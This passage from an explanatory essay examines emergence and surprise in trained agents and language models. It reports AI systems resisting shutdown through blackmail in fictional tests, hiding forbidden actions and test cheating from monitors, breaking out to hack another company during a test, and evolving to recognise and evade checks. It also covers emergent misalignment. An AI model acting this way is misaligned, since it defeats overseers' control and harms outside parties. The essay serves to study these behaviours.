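Forecasting methods have improved since. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution and measure, word by word, how closely the model's predictions match it. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step, so this measure is informative even while the model's test score is at chance. Using measurements from early in training, they forecast accuracy at up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of forecasts based on computation or general prediction error.

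They also used the method to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that they had not used to choose the measures. The rank correlation with the models' real results averaged 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for general prediction error. A smooth trend in predicting ordinary text is thus a poor guide to particular abilities, as Steinhardt's argument would suggest, but better-chosen measures capture much of the information it misses.

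Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when each of 30 small transformers, differing only in random seed, would learn to continue a repeated pattern. The predictor was the formation of an attention head that looks at the previous word, which models need before they can continue a pattern. The order in which the models formed this head closely matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a correlation of 0.977. The head typically formed 975 steps (about 15 per cent of training) before the ability appeared. The fall in training error predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

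Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason. The head gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had blocked the ability itself, while a stricter rule based on more of the mechanism gave none.

All this work starts from an ability that someone has already thought of. Patel and colleagues' method requires an expert's solution, and Howe's requires knowing which internal part comes first. Neither method would have led a researcher to look for box surfing. The strong version therefore remains somewhat plausible, but in a form that is hard to refute, because nobody can count the abilities that haven't been tested for.

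### What carries over between scales

Steinhardt still sees value in experiments on present systems, and argues in another essay in the series that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far. One example is adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and the problem has persisted through large changes in how networks are built and trained. The attacks on KataGo fit this pattern, since they exploited the same kind of weakness as the attacks on much simpler agents.

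The two claims are compatible because a finding about how networks learn or fail can still hold when a trend in a score breaks. Someone in 2019 could not have predicted the hiders' next strategy by extrapolating their reward, but could have predicted that agents would exploit any flaw in the simulator that earned reward.

### Training that spreads too far

Training a model on one thing can also change its behaviour elsewhere, in ways the objective does not name. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that bad behaviour spread far beyond the examples that taught it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying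 that AI should enslave humans.

The same kind of code had no such effect when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. So what the model learned depended on both the code and what it implied about the assistant.

Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns of activity inside the affected models that were associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening these patterns made a model behave worse, and weakening them made it behave better. On this account, pretraining had already taught the model to imitate many characters, and training on insecure code made it more likely to imitate a bad one. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues offered a compatible explanation, that it is easier for a network to learn to be bad in general than to be bad in only one subject. They could train a model to be bad in only one subject, but only by adding a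 penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects.

### Training that doesn't spread far enough

Developers would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mostly attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests the model had to act on its own with software tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

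They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests, with examples in which the assistant behaved well. They then changed what the examples contained. These are the average rates of misbehaviour over three tests, with the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptation in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
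| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the assistant only talked about it. Yet they matched the result of the largest set of close imitations with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

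The models in the last two rows scored about the same on the tests, but the model trained on advice behaved better on a broader automated assessment. An observer with only the test scores could not have distinguished the two models, just as an observer with only the score in matching pennies could not tell which hand a player preferred.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were designed to target the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. These are one company's results on its own models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in an environment that encourages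 it.

A more recent judgement from the same company is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up forbidden actions. The team now puts more effort into tracing the causes of such behaviour and anticipating how training will shape it.

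These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of some kinds of training spread and others didn't, and Lindsey describes how often the attempt falls short in practice. Together with emergent misalignment, they support the general argument's conclusion that training will produce behaviour the objective does not specify. They give less support to the idea that more optimisation is enough to produce more of it. How far a change spreads seems to depend on what a model with a great deal of prior knowledge infers from the examples, and so far researchers have learned how far changes spread mainly by experiment.

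### What competition adds

Most language model pretraining uses a fixed collection of text. A larger network can get closer to the best possible predictions, but the text does not change in response. In competitive training, opponents adapt to the agent and so give it new problems to solve. Without competition, the general argument depends on whatever variety the designers put into the data.

Forecasting is also harder in self-play. In pretraining, the error in predicting text falls smoothly with scale, so researchers can extrapolate it. The return in self-play follows no such trend, and a long plateau can end without warning, as the one before box surfing did.

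Competition also favours any behaviour that makes a rival fail, such as a good block, a misleading movement or an odd posture on the floor. Next-word prediction has no effect quite like this, although a model can learn about deception from what people have written. This bias is a reason to study competitive training separately, even if all large-scale training produces behaviour that its objective does not name.

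Scale still matters in competitive training, as the effect of batch size in hide-and-seek showed. But agents that cycle through the same strategies or overfit to each other learn nothing new from further training, so more scale leads to more new behaviour only if the opponents keep posing problems worth solving.

### From games to language models

The strongest reason to generalise from games to language models is that their training methods are similar. Reinforcement learning on language models uses the same general kind of update that trained the hiders. In the games, such updates produced complex behaviour that nobody had demonstrated to the agents, and specification gaming occurs in both settings.

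The games provide little evidence about which behaviours a language model will learn, or how often. Emergent misalignment depends on the human characters that a language model picks up in pretraining, so no hide-and-seek experiment could have revealed it. The number of strategies in hide-and-seek is also no basis for estimating how many unplanned behaviours a language model will develop.

Steinhardt uses an example from biology to argue that findings can generalize widely. In the twentieth century, molecular biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria, and much of what they learned turned out to apply to humans. The parallel is only partial, because all living things share an ancestry and the biologists already knew a good deal about the larger organisms, whereas hide-and-seek agents and language models share little beyond a family of training algorithms. A result from a game is therefore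 a good reason to run a corresponding experiment on a language model, but it is a poor substitute for that experiment.

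## When is a trained behaviour surprising?

The hide-and-seek reward specifies neither box surfing nor the hiders' running away, but only box surfing surprised the people who built the arena. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and treats it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. By this definition, calling a behaviour surprising is a claim about an observer's expectations, so supporting it requires finding out who the observer was, what they knew about the system and what they expected before they saw the result.

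If the observer gave the behaviour a probability p beforehand, information theory offers a simple measure:

surprise = log₂(1/p)

Surprise is measured in bits. An outcome that the observer thought 50 per cent likely carries 1 bit, and one they thought 1 per cent likely carries 6.6 bits.

The measured surprise depends on how the observer worded the forecast. Suppose someone had thought it 90 per cent likely that seekers would exploit some flaw in the simulator, but only 1 per cent likely that they would ride on boxes. Box surfing fits both descriptions, so it carries 0.15 bits of surprise under the first and 6.6 under the second. Any behaviour looks surprising when described in enough detail, since nobody could predict every step an agent takes.

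### The test of Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère

In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test that makes surprise part of the definition of emergence. Researchers in artificial life build simple artificial creatures and watch what they do, and Ronald and colleagues thought that their field used the word "emergent" too freely. Their test has three conditions:

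1. A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
2. An observer who fully knows the design describes what the whole system does over time, in a different language.
3. The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

People are easily surprised, so the test depends on how long the surprise lasts. A behaviour fails if the observer can quickly work out how the design produces it.

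Langton's ant produces one behaviour that passes the test. The ant moves around a grid of black and white cells, painting each black cell white and turning left, and painting each white cell black and turning right. After a long time it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. A robot with one program for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls will follow a wall, but this behaviour fails the test because anyone who knows the two programs can easily deduce it. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules passed in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that they no longer do, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar.

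Applying the test to trained agents takes some adaptation, because their designers describe the arena and the reward but not the policy. This is how three behaviours from the games do, in the eyes of someone who knows the arena, the reward and the opponents:

| Behaviour | Getting from the design to the behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build forts | Easy: they earn reward for being out of sight, and they can lock boxes that block the view | Fails |
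| Seekers surf on boxes | Hard until someone notices that agents can push themselves along without touching the floor | Passed in 2019, but hardly does now |
| A blocker wins by lying on the floor | Still hard: the posture works through what the runner observes, but this does not explain why that posture makes the runner fall | Passes |

The test becomes too permissive if the observer may be surprised that training works at all. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the label to neural networks that classify patterns and to robots whose behaviour evolved. One of their evolved examples is wall-following, which failed the test when people had programmed its components by hand. They explain that the surprise in evolved robots is mainly about the learning process. On that reading, almost any trained behaviour passes, and the test no longer distinguishes box surfing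 from running away.

Their term for this milder reaction, "unsurprising surprise", is more useful. An engineer who evolves a robot to collect rubbish expects it to work but can't explain how it works. Similarly, someone who trains competing agents can expect behaviour that they haven't thought of.

### Facebook's negotiators

A sceptic can accept all this and still think researchers and journalists exaggerate how surprising trained behaviour is. In the invented hide-and-seek table, anyone could find each side's next strategy by looking for the best number in a row or column. Many behaviours in the real games look about as easy to predict once someone has written down the rules. Racing teams knew about the undercut long before an agent learned it.

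A negotiation experiment at Facebook shows how strong the sceptic's case can be. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two agents divided five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by exchanging messages in English. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Some then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitating model. Some also planned ahead by generating ten candidates for each message, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the candidate with the best expected score.

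Lewis and colleagues report that their agents "learnt to deceive" without any explicit human design. In their example, an agent and a human partner had to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had value to the agent. The agent first offered its partner the ball and asked for everything else. When the partner refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the books and the ball. It scored the maximum of 10, and the partner scored 6.

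Asking for worthless books is a sensible move in this game. The other side can't see what the books are worth to the asker, who loses little by asking and can later give them up as an apparent concession. The designers made the tactic possible by letting an item be worthless to one side and valuable to the other. A reader who knew the rules and had some experience of haggling could have predicted it.

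It is also unclear how often the agents did this. Lewis and colleagues write that they found "numerous cases" but give one example and no count. They do not compare the rate with that of the agent that only imitated people, so the tactic may have come from the human negotiations rather than the reward. The example also comes from an agent that planned ahead, so the search for a good message may have produced the tactic without the agent having learned it.

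Selecting striking examples can make rare events look typical. If 2 per cent of negotiations contain something striking by chance, someone who reads 50 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. A researcher who watches videos from many training runs and publishes the most striking can create the same false impression.

The word "deceive" also goes beyond what Lewis and colleagues observed, which was only a demand followed by a concession. They themselves say that deceit requires forming a hypothesis about what the other side believes. The agents would also begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human negotiations, messages that began with "I agree" often came at the end, and people rarely replied to them with further bargaining. An agent could therefore learn that such openings lead to success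 without any idea of what the other side believes, and it could learn to ask for worthless books in the same way.

The average scores, out of 10 and with failed negotiations counted as zero, give a less flattering picture of the agents' cunning:

| Agent | Its score against the imitating model | Its score against people | People's score | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
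| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both additions did far better than the agent with neither against the imitating model, but no better against people. It outscored its human partners mainly by lowering their scores. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and people often preferred no deal to giving in. Since 80 per cent of the human negotiations had ended in agreement, the imitating model had presumably learned to give in more readily. Stubbornness worked well against that partner, so the behaviour is again easy to explain from the set-up.

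### A secret language

The newspapers were more interested in how the agents' messages drifted away from English when Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn at once. One agent repeated "to me" over and over after mentioning the balls. The Telegraph's headline was that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) described a language that only the two programs understood. The researchers wanted agents that could talk to people, and the newspaper later amended the article to stress that they had not acted out of fear.

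The agents drifted from English because the reward depended only on how they divided the items, not on the language they used. Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal?*, describes the problem and the remedy, which was to keep the partner fixed and mix in further training on human messages. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained at the time that invented languages might sound unexpected to outsiders but had been a subject of research for decades, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017).

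Both sides also credited the agents with more than anyone had shown they could do. Batra suggested that repeating a word might be shorthand for a number of items, and Kahn writes that the altered language conveyed meaning efficiently. Some negotiations in that language did end in a deal, but Lewis and colleagues do not report whether it worked better than English, and some of the repetition may have been meaningless.

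Kahn's article describes a similar alarm in 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, seemed to be asking for private channels where people could not read their messages. The agents were language models that had already been trained, and they were not learning from what happened on the site. Kahn argues that they were imitating science fiction and human posts on sites like Reddit. One investigator traced two of the three most widely shared screenshots to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps, and found that the post in the third did not exist.

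### Emergence without surprise

Krakauer and colleagues would remove surprise from the definition of emergence. They require a simpler description, which in a network must rest on new internal variables that summarise many details and help the network perform its task. They therefore do not consider behaviour alone sufficient evidence of emergence, however surprising it is.

Their example of a promising case is OthelloGPT, a network trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what seemed to be a representation of the board inside it, although a later study described this as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. A comparable study of the hiders would look for an internal variable that tracks whether a fort is closed, then test whether changing it alters what the hiders do. The tests on new tasks in the hide-and-seek experiment did not examine the inside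 of the networks in this way.

Even an internal variable of this kind would not show whether anyone could have predicted the forts or the surfing. A network could form one for a behaviour everyone expected, or produce an unexpected behaviour without one.

### What designers miss

The sceptic's argument about best responses assumes that someone has written down the right rules. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network trained by simulated evolution, won many games by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

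That move is a best response to opponents that crash, but few people would have included the opponents' memory in a description of the game. The hide-and-seek researchers similarly overlooked aspects of their simulator.

Another team, also described by Lehman and colleagues, looked for ways a damaged six-legged robot could walk. The team searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk with its feet never touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This is better evidence of surprise than most, because the result contradicted a definite belief about a particular case.

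In a third example, small robots earned reward for finding food, and each had a blue light that the others could see. When the robots competed with one another, the researchers expected them to stop lighting up at the food, since the light would help their rivals. Some robots kept lighting up but drove behind the food, where the others couldn't see them. The researchers had correctly predicted that rivals would get less information, but not how this would happen. Lehman and colleagues cite only a personal communication for this case.

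The collection has the selection problem that sceptics complain about. Its organisers used mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as the "greatest hits". Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. These cases prove that experts can be wrong about systems they built, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody was asked to send in experiments that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues go too far when they suggest that such surprises may be a universal property of complex evolving systems.

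In hindsight, people tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was. Explaining a known outcome is easier than forecasting it, because a forecaster has to pick it from many others that would have seemed just as reasonable. A sceptic who finds the elbow-walking robot's behaviour obvious should be able to predict what the next robot will do.

### Ng's forecast about deception

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who was first author of the 1999 proof about reward shaping, argued in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024) that abilities grow gradually in machines as they do in people. He described how his two small children had just tried to mislead him in hide-and-seek, but had whispered their plan so loudly that he heard it. He predicted that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, people would "see it coming from far away" and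 have plenty of time to stop it.

Taken literally, this was out of date when Ng wrote it, because Lewis and colleagues had reported deception seven years earlier. However, their evidence that it was deliberate was weak. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten newsletter article, describes a stronger case. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text, and the text showed the model considering how to conceal what it had done. The same model once posted details of a successful break-out on public websites, which would be odd for a system that consistently aimed to hide its actions.

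Ng's forecast was partly right. Many people did foresee deception, and the kind of monitoring Ng recommended caught this example. The prediction that there would be plenty of time to stop it has been less accurate. Developers have found attempts to conceal forbidden actions in models they had already trained, and are still looking for the causes.

The reasoning also has a gap, because an ability can grow gradually without giving much warning. A cover story fails if any one of its details is wrong, so success at deceiving people may rise abruptly, as scores do when every digit of an answer must be right. Monitoring can make this worse by selecting for behaviour that it cannot detect. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any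 that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. When the researcher made the test look like the normal environment, they evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed the test.

Nobody can score Ng's forecast exactly, since it gives no date and doesn't define deliberate deception or "plenty of time".

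### Forecasting contests

Contests avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the forecasters' combined prediction was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One participant, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue.

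A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with proven records of predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The questions ranged well beyond AI, so this does not show that the groups were equally good at predicting AI progress. Still, it is some reason to invite outsiders to forecast an experiment's results instead of relying on the people who designed it.

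Forecasters in these contests predicted quantities that someone had already named. The results show that people can predict benchmark scores fairly well over a year, which counts against the idea that AI progress constantly takes everyone by surprise. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted elbow-walking or box surfing, because forecasters would have had to think of the behaviour as well as judge how likely it was.

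### New or expected?

In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers, and people disagreed about whether this was surprising. A BBC headline called the attack "unprecedented". Astral Codex Ten replied that nothing about it was "conceptually new or surprising", because models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best people. It also cited *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario which argued that training models to complete tasks would lead them to pursue success in ways their developers did not intend.

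The two descriptions are compatible because people can expect an unprecedented event, as they did the first Moon landing. The disagreement also depends on how detailed a forecast should be. *AI 2027* anticipated the general kind of behaviour, but Astral Codex Ten does not cite a forecast that a model would attack an outside company during a test that summer.

People's actions before an event are also evidence of what they expected. OpenAI had tried to keep the model off the internet, so someone there had considered that it might misuse access. But the company relied on that barrier, and it seems not to have learned that its own model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face reported the attack. This suggests OpenAI thought an escape was unlikely, whatever outside commentators expected.

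### What a fair test would need

A fair test of surprise would have observers write down their expectations before training, as Ronald and colleagues suggested. For a competitive game, the researchers would publish the reward, the rules and the simulator's code, then ask forecasters to list the behaviours they expected, with a probability for each. Forecasters would also give a probability that agents would learn something not on their list. The researchers and forecasters would agree beforehand how specific a prediction must be, so that "the agents will exploit a bug" could not count as a prediction of box surfing.

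Some forecasters should come from outside the team, because designers may share the same blind spots and they benefit if their results look remarkable. Outsiders would need the code as well as a summary of the game, since a summary of hide-and-seek would probably omit how the simulator applies forces.

The researchers would then train agents with many random seeds and report every run. A behaviour that appears in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs, so even a fairly large experiment can miss it. If it appears once, a report on that run alone would make it look typical. People who had not read the forecasts could describe randomly chosen episodes in physical terms, such as "moves left, then right, before kicking", and use words like "fools" only where a further test had shown an effect on the opponent.

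The results would prove the forecasters wrong only if behaviours they considered unlikely appeared more often than they had predicted, across several games. One unexpected behaviour would not be enough, because someone who gives each of 20 behaviours a 5 per cent chance should expect to see about one of them. Hide-and-seek could not be one of the games, because anyone qualified to take part has probably read about the forts, the ramps and the surfing.
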